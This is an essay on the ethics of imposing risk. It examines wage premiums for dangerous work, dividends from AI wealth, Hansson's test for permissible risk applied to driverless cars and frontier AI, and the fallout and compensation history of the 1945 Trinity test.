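Dorman and Hagstrom (1998), in *Wage Compensation for Dangerous Work Revisited*, argued that researchers may mistake high wages for hazard pay when dangerous industries pay well because they face little competition or use a lot of expensive machinery. They used American survey data from 1982 and added measures of each industry's characteristics, such as the value it produced per worker. The only hazard premium they could still detect went to union members. Non-union workers in riskier jobs appeared to earn less than similar workers in safer ones.

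Defenders reply that the usual studies make the premium look too small. Dorman says in Gelman's post that every economist who reviewed the paper he wrote with Boden made this objection. Surveys record workers' age and schooling but not everything that makes them valuable to an employer. More valuable workers can obtain both higher pay and safer conditions, so studies that cannot identify these workers will make dangerous work look worse paid than it is. Both biases may be present, and neither side can show which is larger merely by pointing to the variables the other has left out.

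Some economists have tried to work around the missing information by following the same people as they change jobs, since a person's abilities stay much the same. Lavetti (2023), in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets*, reports that this method reduced the bias from unmeasured ability but drew attention to other biases. He describes "persistent credibility challenges" in the estimates.

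The differences between groups of workers bear more directly on consent. Dorman and Boden collected several, mostly from studies by Viscusi and his co-authors. In one study, the percentage premium for a given risk was almost 50 percent higher for the best-paid quarter of workers than for the worst-paid quarter. In another, Black workers' premium was less than 60 percent of white workers'. A 2020 study found that Mexican immigrants in more dangerous industries earned less than those in safer ones. In an earlier review of ten American studies by Viscusi and a colleague, nine found that union members received more than non-union workers for the same risk.

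Viscusi and his co-authors attribute the difference between high and low earners to people with more money placing a higher value on safety. That explanation fails for the Mexican immigrants, because it implies that they would give up pay to be in more danger. Dorman and Boden think bargaining power explains the pattern better, though they warn that the group results have all the weaknesses of the original method.

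In *The Effect of Local Area Unemployment on Compensating Wage Differentials*, Bender and Mridha tested whether workers receive more pay for risk when low local unemployment gives them bargaining power. They compared the pay of 42,429 workers in American cities between 1996 and 2001 with the rate of non-fatal injury and illness in their industries. By the usual method, one more case per 100 workers was associated with 0.26 percent more pay. When they let this premium vary with local unemployment, it was 0.57 percent in a city with no unemployment and fell by 0.07 percentage points for each extra point of unemployment, so it would disappear at about 8 percent unemployment. For non-union workers it would disappear at just under 5 percent, while for union members it hardly changed with unemployment.

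One would expect this pattern if workers get hazard pay only when they can afford to leave, and it supports Shrader-Frechette's emphasis on alternatives. However, Bender and Mridha acknowledge that almost all their results would lose statistical significance under a more cautious method of calculating the margins of error.

Greenberg, Greenstone and colleagues (2021) studied a setting where the payments were explicit. Between 2002 and 2010, about 430,000 American soldiers decided whether to re-enlist, while both the bonuses and the risk of death varied widely. Their choices implied a value of only $500,000 to $900,000 per statistical life, less than a tenth of the usual civilian estimates. The result shows that the estimate depends heavily on whose choices are studied, but it does not prove the civilian figures wrong, because people who have already joined an army may mind danger less than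 most.

In 1980 the economist Brown summed up the research as "some clear support for the theory but an uncomfortable number of exceptions". *Job Amenities and Earnings Inequality* quotes this summary with approval, and it still seems about right. Some workers probably receive a premium for danger, but nobody has shown that the premium is general or that it fully compensates them. The workers with the least power to refuse a job appear to receive the smallest premiums.

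### Sharing the wealth from AI

A miner who quits escapes the danger of the mine, but an AI researcher who quits still faces whatever risk their former employer's models pose to everyone. The rest of the public faces the same risk without ever having been paid by the company.

Several proposals would give the public a share of the wealth from AI. Sam Altman's *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) suggested that the United States tax large companies and private land at 2.5 percent of their value each year and distribute the proceeds to all adult citizens. He estimated that this could pay each of them about $13,500 a year within a decade. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposed that AI companies promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large future profits, such as those above 1 percent of the world's output. In 2025 Anthropic published a list of policy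 ideas that included national wealth funds with stakes in AI.

None of these is a payment for risk. The amount would depend on how much money AI makes, not on how dangerous it is, so a company that doubled the danger without raising its profits would owe nothing more. Under the windfall clause, a company that endangered everyone and then failed commercially would owe nothing. The people paid would also not be the same as the people at risk. Altman's fund would pay only Americans, but a pandemic engineered with the help of AI could kill people anywhere. The proposals are more like the annual payment Alaskans receive from the state's oil fund, which gives residents a share of a common resource and does not compensate them for the hazards of drilling.

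Hazard pay comes while the worker is in danger, whereas these payments would mostly come after AI had produced large gains, and anyone it killed before then would receive nothing. This difference in timing would matter even if, as a supporter might answer, the purpose of a payment doesn't matter as long as it leaves people better off.

A government could make a dividend more like hazard pay by charging each developer a fee that rose with the estimated danger of its model, and distributing the money before the model was released. The fee would give developers the same incentive to reduce danger that employers have in Adam Smith's theory. But someone would have to estimate the risk, and as Häggström observed, no reliable estimate exists.

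### The price of a worldwide risk

Suppose for illustration that a new model carried a 1 percent risk of killing everyone, the same risk that Häggström's taxi driver proposed to take at the bridge. With the $11.8 million average from Kniesner and colleagues, the calculation is:

0.01 × $11,800,000 = $118,000 per person

$118,000 × 8,000,000,000 people = $944 trillion

The world produces roughly $120 trillion of goods and services a year, so the bill would equal nearly eight years of world output. Altman's fund would need almost nine years to pay each American adult the $118,000. At the soldiers' much lower values, the total would be $40 trillion to $72 trillion, still at least a third of a year's output.

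The $11.8 million figure is for the United States. *The value of a statistical life* (Kniesner and Viscusi, 2019) notes that estimates for other countries are generally lower, because people pay more for safety as their incomes rise. If a developer paid local rates, it would owe a farmer in Bangladesh far less than an office worker in Boston for the same chance of death. A single worldwide rate would avoid this, but no market has produced one.

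The calculation also misuses the value of a statistical life by applying it to a large risk. Kniesner and Viscusi define the value as a "local tradeoff rate" between money and the risk of death, so it holds for small changes in the risks people already face. The risk here is a hundred times the one-in-10,000 risk in Dorman and Boden's example.

Economic theory predicts that the price per unit of risk will rise as the risk grows. Let *p* be the chance of death and *U*(*w*) the well-being that a person gets from an income of *w* if she lives. For simplicity, count death as zero and ignore anything she might leave to others. Her expected well-being is then (1 − *p*)*U*(*w*). To keep it constant as the risk increases, her income must rise at the rate

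d*w*/d*p* = *U*(*w*) / [(1 − *p*)*U*′(*w*)]

where *U*′(*w*) is the well-being she gets from one more dollar. As *p* rises, the denominator shrinks because she is less likely to be alive to spend the money. By then she has also received more compensation, so another dollar does less for her and she has more to lose by dying. Each further increase in risk therefore costs more than the one before.

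As predicted, the value of a statistical life implied by the soldiers' choices rose with the risk among soldiers of the same type. In another version of the study, Greenberg and Greenstone describe the increase as rapid. They also estimate that when the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq quadrupled soldiers' risk of death, the loss to each soldier was equivalent to $2,355 a year, or roughly 8 percent of pay.

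At some level of risk, no payment may be enough. If a person values her present life at 1 and death at 0, and unlimited wealth would raise the value of her life only to 1.005, then taking a 1 percent risk of death for unlimited wealth would be worth 0.99 × 1.005, or about 0.995. That is less than 1, so she should refuse the risk at any price. She could still reasonably accept ordinary hazard pay for a one-in-10,000 risk. The 1.005 is invented, and someone who cared more about money would accept larger risks. The $11.8 million average does not measure any individual's limit.

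Wages also reflect the preferences of people who took the job. If one person would accept a dangerous job for an extra $1,000 and another would want $50,000, the employer hires the first and the second works elsewhere. A worldwide risk from AI falls on both of them. To get everyone's consent, the developer would have to pay even the most reluctant person enough to agree, and some people would refuse any amount.

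A mining company can compensate its miners because its customers, who don't share the miners' risk, produce things that the miners want to buy. If everyone on Earth received $118,000 at once, there would be nobody outside the group to supply the extra goods, and prices would rise until the money bought only what the world could produce. The developer could compensate everyone in real terms only if AI created enough new wealth.

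### A payment that nobody can refuse

In Adam Smith's theory, workers can influence the pay for dangerous work by refusing to do it. An employer has to pay more to keep people from going elsewhere, and each refusal gives it another reason to raise the wage or fix the hazard. A developer that sent everyone a cheque and then released its model would face no such pressure. The developer or a government would choose the amount, as under Calabresi and Melamed's liability rule, and anyone who returned the cheque would still bear the risk.

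Military conscription is a closer comparison to imposed AI risk than hazard pay is. *Economic Cost of Conscription* estimates the cost of the Vietnam draft from how young men responded to it, either by enlisting or by going to college, which could defer their service. The draft cost the marginal recruit, one who was close to choosing otherwise, about $115,000 in 2009 dollars. If the government had paid every conscript that amount, they would all still have been forced to serve. The payment would have covered the loss for some, but men who dreaded the war more would still have been worse off, and they could not have held out for a better offer as a civilian worker can.

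Shrader-Frechette holds that consent and compensation can each make a questionable act less bad without making it right. By that standard, a payment for AI risk that people could not refuse would still be better than none. The evidence on wages suggests one way to make the payment more like a negotiated price. Hazard premiums are best documented among union members, who can refuse dangerous work together. A public body with the power to block an AI release could bargain similarly for everyone exposed, but its deal would also bind people who would have rejected every offer.

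## Driverless cars on public roads: Hansson's test for permissible risk

Unlike a miner, who can bargain with an employer, a pedestrian is put at risk by drivers she has never met and who don't pay her for the risk. Yet few people conclude that driving is wrong. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has tried to explain why it is permissible without requiring drivers to get everyone's consent or pay them in advance. Driverless cars are a hard case for his account because a few companies introduced them on streets used by many people who had not asked for them.

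### From a right against risk to a fair system

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, begins with a prima facie right not to be put at risk by other people's actions, meaning a right that holds unless a strong enough reason overrides it. Since an absolute right would paralyse society, Hansson asks which reasons are strong enough, and calls this the exemption problem. He adds that such a reason overrides the right without cancelling it. A driver who was entitled to be on the road may therefore still owe something to a person he injures.

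Risk analysts usually accept a risk if the total benefits exceed the total expected harm. Hansson objects that these totals don't show who benefits and who bears the risk. He gives the example of a polluting factory in Sweden whose economic benefits to the whole country outweigh the danger to health. The factory passes the analysts' test, even though its neighbours bear all the danger and receive only a small share of the benefits.

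Adding up expected deaths can also require sacrificing one person. Suppose gas is leaking in a chemical plant and only one repairman knows how to stop it. If he goes in, he will fix the leak but has a 90 percent chance of dying in an explosion. The alternative is to release the gas outside, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a one-in-1,000 chance of being killed. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if he goes in and 10 if the gas is released, so anyone minimising expected deaths must send him in. Hansson claims only that a rational person could refuse to send the repairman because it would be unfair to him, not that releasing the gas is right.

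At the other extreme, a rule could allow a risk only if its benefit to the person exposed outweighs the risk to her. That would end road traffic, since a resident of Stockholm gains nothing from most of the car trips that endanger her. Hansson therefore considers the whole arrangement rather than each trip. If we are each allowed to endanger the other by driving, we may both be better off than if nobody drove.

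This kind of reciprocity covers only people who exchange the same risk. Hansson imagines a factory near your home that pollutes your air to make something you never use, while a distant factory pollutes someone else's air to make something you do use. If that person uses what your local factory makes, each of you bears a risk for the other's benefit. To allow such exchanges, he broadens the rule to permit any exposure that is part of a social system of risk-taking that benefits the exposed person overall.

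The broader rule still permits unjust arrangements. In a society with two classes, the upper class might live in safety while the lower class did all the dangerous work and was only slightly better off than it would be outside society. The rule would allow this because everyone gains. Hansson's final version therefore requires an equitable system of risk-taking, meaning a fair social practice in which people expose one another to risks and each exposed person benefits.

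Hansson's test explains the difference between Smith's toaster and his 100,000 revolvers better than a probability threshold does. The man making toast and his neighbour both gain from a practice that lets people use kitchen appliances, but a stranger gains nothing from a practice of firing revolvers at people, however unlikely the gun is to be loaded.

### Justice, acceptance and influence

Hansson expanded the rule in chapter 6 of his 2013 book *The Ethics of Risk*, and *Risk, Overdiagnosis and Ethical Justifications* (Rogers, Entwistle and Carter, 2019) quotes the expanded version. A person's exposure to a risk must belong to a social practice that is "persistently justice-seeking" and benefits her overall, and she must in fact accept that practice by using what it offers her. She must also have as much say over her exposure as everyone in a similar position could have without losing the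 social benefits that justify the risk.

A justice-seeking practice need not be perfectly just, partly because it is unclear what a perfectly just distribution of risk would be. But the people who run it must keep trying to make it fairer, especially by limiting the risks to those who are already badly off. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Hansson adds that one may require such a system to remove, or compensate for, inequalities caused by disease and disability.

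The acceptance condition is a form of tacit consent. The influence condition rules out a benevolent dictator who distributes risks fairly but consults nobody. It also gives no one a veto, since vetoes would end the practice and its benefits. Everyone should have the largest equal share of influence that still lets the practice continue.

Rogers and her co-authors applied the test to three kinds of preventive healthcare that can lead to overdiagnosis, a diagnosis that does the patient more harm than good. The three were an idealised breast-screening programme, publicly funded and open to all women, commercial genome testing, and a guideline that lowered the threshold for diagnosing high blood pressure. None passed, and all three failed the condition on influence. Hansson says little about whether a practice must meet every condition in full, so these failures may count against the practices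 or may mean that the test is too strict.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo driven by Uber's software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was testing the car with one employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Herzberg was the first pedestrian known to have been killed by a self-driving car.

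The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software changed its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and discarded the record of her movement each time, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside a crosswalk. They had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while the software was driving, and had programmed a one-second delay before hard braking to avoid false alarms.

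The employee had been looking at her phone. The board named her inattention as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's poor supervision of its operators and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The employee pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

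Philosophers had been writing about crashes of this kind since about 2014 (Nyholm 2018). Much of their work was about dilemmas, such as whether a car should swerve into one person to save five. Hansson, Belin and Lundgren (2021) write in *Self-Driving Vehicles* that this focus is far too narrow and that the dilemmas are improbable. Herzberg's death supports their view, since the car failed to predict where she was going and did not choose between victims. Uber could also have run the test more safely.

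Herzberg was crossing outside a crosswalk, which the board listed as a contributing factor. But pedestrians often do this, and a system of risk-taking has to work for people as they actually behave. Unlike Uber, Herzberg had no way to know that the car was experimental.

### What the crash records show

Driverless cars have become much safer since then, though most of the evidence comes from the companies that run them. Researchers at Waymo, the largest American operator, published a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles that its cars drove with nobody at the wheel, up to January 2025. They estimated that the cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Waymo later reported similar results for 127 million miles up to September 2025.

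The reinsurer Swiss Re analyzed insurance claims covering 25 million miles and found 92 percent fewer claims for bodily injury. The analysis is only partly independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage data and some of its employees co-wrote the paper.

Federal regulators have required companies to report crashes since 2021, so outsiders can check individual incidents. But they can't calculate a crash rate, because the reports omit the miles driven. Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding of the University of Central Florida instead compared the circumstances of automated and human-driven crashes. In 2024 they reported that automated cars did better in most situations, but had about five times the odds of a crash at dawn or dusk and about twice the odds when turning. Their data included few crashes in poor light, and some of the vehicles were older than Waymo's current fleet.

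Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. The US has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet with average human drivers would have about 1.5 deaths in 127 million miles. A fleet no safer than that would still have about a one in five chance of no deaths over that distance. Pedestrians make up less than a fifth of those killed, so the evidence about their risk of death is even weaker.

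A company can also withhold what it knows. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits after accusing it of leaving out the dragging when it described the crash to officials. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report with federal investigators.

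### A pedestrian who never rides

A woman who walks everywhere and will never use a robotaxi can still gain from them if they replace more dangerous human drivers. If Waymo's figure for injuries is right and holds elsewhere, driverless traffic would have to grow to more than twelve times the human traffic it replaced before it injured as many pedestrians. If robotaxis mostly replaced buses and trains, she would be exposed to more cars and might gain nothing.

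Hansson and colleagues warn that people may tolerate so few accidents caused by driverless vehicles that they delay a system that would make roads much safer. On Hansson's test, that delay matters to the pedestrian too, because the current system also exposes her to risk. But this argument depends on evidence that the new cars are safer. Uber had no such evidence in 2018, so it could not have defended its road test on the grounds that it reduced Herzberg's own risk that night. The benefits would have gone mainly to people who walked or drove years later.

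Two drivers endanger each other, but a pedestrian poses almost no risk to the passengers in a two-tonne car. This is also true when a human is driving, so the simplest kind of reciprocity, in which people impose similar risks on each other, never justified exposing people who do not drive. They have to benefit in some other way, for example from ambulances, deliveries and buses. Driverless cars make the risk even less reciprocal, because the company that profits from each trip cannot be physically injured, and its engineers may live in another city.

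It is also doubtful that she accepts the practice by using its advantages. She uses roads that driverless cars share, but her only practical way to avoid them is to stay at home. Rogers and colleagues make the same point about patients, whose tolerance of the risks in an existing health system is little evidence of what they would accept if they had other options.

Fairness may depend on future decisions about who may use the roads and on what terms. Hansson and colleagues foresee that if passengers can buy faster passage, traffic may become segregated by income. A pedestrian might then wait longer at crossings so that wealthier people could travel without stopping. Even if she were safer than before, she could object that others had taken most of the benefit.

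Residents had little influence over whether driverless cars were allowed on their roads. Arizona's governor used an executive order to invite companies to test there, and the residents of Tempe did not vote on it. In August 2023 California's utilities commission voted three to one to let Waymo and Cruise charge for rides in San Francisco at all hours, despite the city's objections. Elected politicians appoint the commissioners, so residents had some indirect influence, but much less than the companies applying for permission.

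Reed Mobility's *Ethical Roads* (2023) describes one way to give the public more influence over self-driving vehicles. Society would express its expectations of the vehicles as mathematical "ethical goal functions", with some input from the affected communities. A city could then decide how much room a car must leave a cyclist, or how much it should slow down near a school. This would give communities influence over how the cars behave, but they might also want a say in whether the cars are allowed on their roads at all.

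British law goes some way towards this. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to consult groups representing road users and then set safety principles under which self-driving cars will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or texting.

### Who pays an injured pedestrian

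Herzberg's husband and daughter settled privately with Uber within two weeks. A family whose loss attracted less publicity might have had to spend years proving whether the carmaker, the software company or the person behind the wheel was at fault.

Britain dealt with this problem before driverless cars were in general use, through the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured car causes an accident while lawfully driving itself, the insurer must pay the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. This is a form of no-fault compensation, because the victim has to show that the car caused her injury but not that anyone was negligent. The insurer may pay less if her own carelessness contributed to the accident. The rule applies only to vehicles the government has approved as self-driving, so it might not cover an experimental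 car with a safety operator, like the one that killed Herzberg.

Hansson's conditions do not mention insurance, but a rule like this makes the system fairer. Passengers and owners pay for some of the harm through their premiums, and the pedestrian, who already bears the danger, is spared the cost and uncertainty of suing companies that know far more about the software than she does. An insurer's payment does much less for someone who has died, so the rule cannot replace the requirement that the cars be safe.

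### Drawing the boundary and measuring the advantage

The result of Hansson's test depends heavily on what counts as one system, and a company can make almost any risk look acceptable by treating it as part of a large and useful one. Herzberg probably gained from road transport as a whole. She is less likely to have gained from driverless cars as they were in 2018, and it is hard to see what she gained from Uber's decision to use one operator instead of two.

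Erman and Möller (2018) report in *The Interdependence of Risk and Moral Theory* that Hansson thinks there is no ethically neutral way to structure a decision. Someone has to choose which issues belong together, and that choice reflects values. If so, his influence condition should also cover that choice. Otherwise, a company could set the decision's boundaries in its own favour and then comply with the condition.

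Rogers and her colleagues encountered this difficulty in healthcare. Almost everyone gains from having a health system, but it would work well without a guideline that labels more people as having high blood pressure. Their example suggests that we can limit the problem by assessing a risk separately whenever people could have the benefits without it. Engineers could have developed driverless cars with two operators in each test vehicle, so the benefits of driverless cars do not justify the added risk of using only one.

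Hansson also does not specify how large the advantage must be. His example of the two classes shows that a slight gain is not enough if others gain far more, but he gives no measure of a fair share. Whether the advantage is large enough also depends on what the car is compared with. A driverless car slightly safer than the average human driver improves on today's traffic, but a pedestrian could still complain if the company had left out an inexpensive sensor that would have made the car much safer.

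Whether a system works to Herzberg's advantage also depends on when it is judged. Judged by its outcome, no system that killed her did. Many contractualists, philosophers who ask whether each affected person could agree to a practice, avoid this problem by comparing each person's chances of harm and benefit beforehand. Others, as Erman and Möller explain, defend judging by the actual effects. Hansson's account has to judge beforehand if it is to permit ordinary driving, since some people will always die on the roads. That makes it less protective than it first appears, because "her advantage" then means only that her likely benefits outweigh her risk of harm, and she may still be killed.

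The other difficulty is whether benefits in one area of life can compensate for risks in another. The example of the two factories implies that they can. But tracing every exchange across a society is almost impossible, and Rogers and her colleagues report that Hansson recommends considering risks and benefits within a sector, such as transport or healthcare. This prevents a carmaker from counting cheap groceries as compensation for dangerous streets. The restriction could also rule out reasonable exchanges, since a hospital's benefits to a town might justify some extra traffic on the roads around it.

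The requirement of equal influence is also a problem, because ordinary citizens have few formal opportunities to shape traffic law, even though driving is Hansson's own example of an acceptable practice. Rogers and colleagues observe that a government could give everybody equal influence by giving nobody any, which would defeat the requirement's purpose. Hansson's wording partly avoids this, because it requires as much influence as people can have without losing the benefits. By that standard, existing traffic regulation probably fails too, unless voting for the politicians who appoint the regulators counts as enough influence.

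### Steigleder's alternative

The German philosopher Klaus Steigleder also starts from rights, but he gives more weight to the person who creates the risk. Steigleder (2012) defends two principles in *Risk and Rights*. Everyone has a right not to be exposed to a risk of relevant harm without sufficient reason, and everyone has a right, within limits, to do things that endanger others. He derives both from the dignity of persons, who need security and freedom of action to lead their own lives.

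Hansson divides risks into two types. A general ban on F-risks, or risks to freedom, would restrict people's freedom too much. A general permission to impose W-risks, or risks to well-being, would leave the people exposed to them too insecure, so anyone who imposes such a risk needs a sufficient reason.

Making toast and driving carefully are both plausibly F-risks, so Steigleder can permit them without showing that each neighbour or pedestrian gains. This avoids much of the dispute over how to measure each person's advantage. A hermit who wants nothing from modern transport is therefore a much smaller problem for Steigleder than for Hansson.

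The drawback is that somebody has to decide where freedom ends, and people who create risks will describe them as F-risks. A driverless-car company would have trouble doing so, because it is not a person whose dignity entitles it to freedom of action. It could appeal to its passengers' freedom, particularly that of blind people, who cannot drive. This is a good argument for a mature service, but it does little to justify Uber's test in Tempe, which carried no such passengers.

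Steigleder allows one person's more important rights to take priority over another's less important ones, so you may damage someone's property to save a life. But he holds that nobody may sacrifice one person for others, however many. A small risk to a pedestrian is not a sacrifice, so he would not prohibit it on that ground alone. His principle does rule out a company knowingly giving up a few lives now to save more later, and Hansson would agree.

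### The test applied to frontier AI

Releasing a frontier model also puts people who do not use it at risk, but the evidence about that risk is much poorer. Waymo could compare its cars with human drivers because there are millions of ordinary crashes to count. Hansson accepts this kind of reasoning for car safety, where a rule that minimises expected deaths will fairly reliably reduce actual deaths over many accidents. He denies that it works for extreme events such as nuclear war, because one such event can outweigh everything else and there is no long run in which the results average out. The same objection applies to human extinction from AI.

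Whether frontier AI works to each exposed person's advantage is contested. Someone with an incurable disease might reasonably accept a 1 percent risk of extinction for a good chance of a cure. A healthy twenty-year-old man in a rich country has only about a 1 percent chance of dying in the next ten years, so even if AI removed every other cause of death over that time, it would do little more than offset the risk it had added. He might gain more in later decades, or from greater wealth, but these benefits are as uncertain as the danger. Hansson requires an advantage for every exposed person, so the patient's gain does not justify the risk to the young man.

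By the reasoning that separates the blood-pressure guideline from healthcare as a whole, a developer has to justify the added risk of a more powerful general model by its added benefits. The benefits of existing AI, such as software that reads medical scans, don't count towards this, because hospitals could keep using that software if nobody released the new model.

Drivers impose risk on each other reciprocally because each may do to the others what they do to him. AI development lacks this simple reciprocity, since almost nobody outside a few companies can build a frontier model. Most people would not be safer if they could build one, and wider access would make the risk more mutual but quite possibly larger. Developers bear the risk of extinction themselves, but that does not make the arrangement reciprocal. Häggström's taxi driver would also have died in the crash, and his passenger could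 still refuse the jump. The case for release therefore has to rest on the broader exchange of different risks and benefits.

The present arrangement also falls short on fairness. Free or cheap chatbots spread some of the benefits widely, but people without internet access bear the global risks too, and no developer owes them a share of its gains. A windfall clause or a worldwide dividend would help if it were binding and reached people who never use AI. Rules for compensating injured people would also help with smaller harms. The British insurance rule works because a pedestrian can usually identify the car that hit her, but someone who loses her savings to a fraudster may never find out whether he used AI, or which company's model it was.

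Hansson describes a similar difficulty with chemicals. If exposure to a substance raises the rate of lung cancer among 1,000 people from 10 percent to 10.5 percent, about five more of them will fall ill, but nobody can identify those five or distinguish the increase from chance. Widespread harms from AI could be just as hard to detect. A fair system might therefore need a fund that compensates victims without requiring them to trace their loss to a particular model.

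The clearest failure is unequal influence. Everyone on Earth is similarly exposed to a risk of extinction, so Hansson's condition implies that the head of an AI company should have no more influence over that risk than a farmer in Bangladesh. At present the executive can decide whether to release a model, while the farmer cannot vote for the government that regulates the company. The condition would give the farmer an equal share of influence, presumably through representatives, but not a veto.

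Steigleder's principles lead to a similar demand for different reasons. Writing ordinary software is plausibly an F-risk, but a general permission to release systems that might kill everyone would make all of us insecure, so that risk belongs among the W-risks. A developer would need a sufficient reason to release such a system. This duty would hold even if the probability of harm were unknown, because Steigleder counts any realistic possibility of harm as a risk.

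To pass Hansson's test, developers would have to give outside investigators enough evidence to judge the danger before release, and share the gains with people who bear the risk but do not use the product. A public body would also need the power to refuse a release, and it would have to represent the people exposed, including those in countries with no AI industry. California suspended Cruise's permits after one of its cars injured someone, and other companies could learn from the crash. A regulator can correct mistakes this way for many of AI's smaller harms, but it would have to act before a mistake that could cause extinction.

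## The 1945 Trinity test: a risk to everyone decided by a few

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 in New Mexico's Jornada del Muerto desert. The test, code-named Trinity, raised two possible dangers for people outside the project. Physicists had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth, which turned out to be impossible. Fallout, the radioactive debris that settles after a nuclear explosion, reached nearby ranches and towns. Nobody asked these people to consent to either risk, and the government began to compensate New Mexico's residents for the fallout only eighty years later.

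### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked a group of about eight colleagues whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can release energy if they collide hard enough to react. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to make more nuclei react, the burning could spread around the world. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, by the journalist John Horgan, reproduces a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Bethe recalled that he had looked at the problem and found ignition "incredibly unlikely", and that Teller later had Emil Konopinski study it in more detail at the laboratory.

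Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a report dated 1946. Hot air gains energy from nuclear reactions but also loses it, mainly because fast-moving electrons give off radiation that escapes through the transparent air around them. The physicists compared the two rates at each temperature *T*:

*S*(*T*) = energy lost per second ÷ energy gained per second

The burning could sustain itself only if *S* fell below 1. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so the physicists chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger, such as that every close collision would cause a reaction.

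Even so, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature, according to the report's abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The margin was narrowest just above 100 billion degrees, at a factor of about 1.6. To start a self-sustaining reaction, a bomb would have had to heat a sphere of air 57 metres in radius to roughly that temperature. That would take the complete fission of more than 1,000 tonnes of material, whereas the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

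The report concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread. It left open a remote chance that some more complicated kind of burning could sustain itself, and its last sentence called for further work because the argument was complex and the experimental basis poor. Häggström quotes that sentence and writes that the test went ahead despite it. But the report is dated the year after the test, so it does not show that anyone overruled a written warning. Bethe said the physicists had settled the matter beforehand. On the morning of the test, he worried that a component he had helped design would fail. Enrico Fermi was joking when he offered to take bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire.

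### Compton's threshold

Compton may have been less certain. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview in which he reportedly said it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. According to the magazine Nautilus, Buck wrote that Compton would let the project proceed only if the chance of destroying the world was less than three in a million. Horgan gives the odds as slightly less than one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Bethe later said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been no chance of ignition. The 1946 report compares rates of energy gain and loss but does not convert them into odds, so the origin of both figures is unclear.

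If Compton did set the limit at three in a million, the expected number of deaths at that limit would have been:

2,300,000,000 people × 0.000003 = 6,900 deaths in 1945

8,000,000,000 people × 0.000003 = 24,000 deaths today

With odds of one in three million, the totals would be about 770 and 2,700. These figures exclude people not yet born. Häggström cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10^16 future people, which would raise the expected loss at Compton's limit to 30 billion lives. But he is wary of basing a moral verdict on a tiny probability multiplied by a huge number.

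A three-in-a-million risk is small for any one person. At the $11.8 million value of a statistical life used earlier for hazard pay, advance compensation would have been about $35 each, and many people might have accepted it. But Compton worked for one wartime government and had no authority to accept the risk for Swedes, Brazilians or Japanese children.

Whether a scientist wronged everyone else by going ahead with the test depends on what he believed about the risk. Bethe had in effect ruled out a catastrophe, so unlike the man who played Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger, he had no reason to think he was imposing that risk on anyone. If Compton thought that a three-in-a-million chance of catastrophe remained, he was gambling with everyone's lives, and the later discovery that it was impossible would not excuse him.

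### The fallout in New Mexico

The bomb exploded on a steel tower about 30 metres high, close enough to the ground for the fireball to draw in soil and make it radioactive. Army monitors followed the cloud, and troops stood ready to evacuate residents but moved nobody. The commander of a nearby airbase told newspapers that an ammunition store had blown up. Families lacked the information they needed to protect themselves, and went on drinking rainwater that had run off their roofs and milk from animals that grazed outdoors.

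Nobody measured what people ate and drank, so researchers have had to reconstruct the doses from sparse readings and later interviews. In 2020 a team at the US National Cancer Institute estimated that the fallout would cause 80 to 530 thyroid cancers and 210 to 460 other solid cancers by 2034 among the roughly 580,000 people living in New Mexico at the time. The same population would have about 183,000 solid cancers without the fallout. Most cancers among the exposed probably have other causes, although the fallout may account for 17 to 58 percent of thyroid cancers in the five worst-affected counties. Infant deaths in the state also rose in 1945, but nobody has established whether fallout caused the increase.

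### Compensation after eighty years

Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act in 1990 so that people with certain illnesses could receive payment for exposure to nuclear tests or uranium without having to sue. In it, Congress apologized and acknowledged that the government had exposed people involuntarily. The Act paid $50,000 to "downwinders", people who had lived where the fallout landed and later developed one of the listed cancers, but only in parts of Nevada, Utah and Arizona. Military Times' *Bad actors use bogus offers to go after payouts to families affected* (2026) reports that the government said it left out New Mexico because it had too little data on Trinity's fallout. The government had failed to collect much of that data. Shrader-Frechette's rule that uncertainty cannot justify unequal protection would have required at least equal treatment until better evidence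 arrived.

New Mexico's downwinders were nearly added to the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act in 2024, but House Speaker Mike Johnson blocked the measure, according to El Chuqueño's *We're Still Bombing New Mexico*. The law expired that year. Congress revived it in July 2025 as part of a large tax and spending bill and extended it to all of New Mexico.

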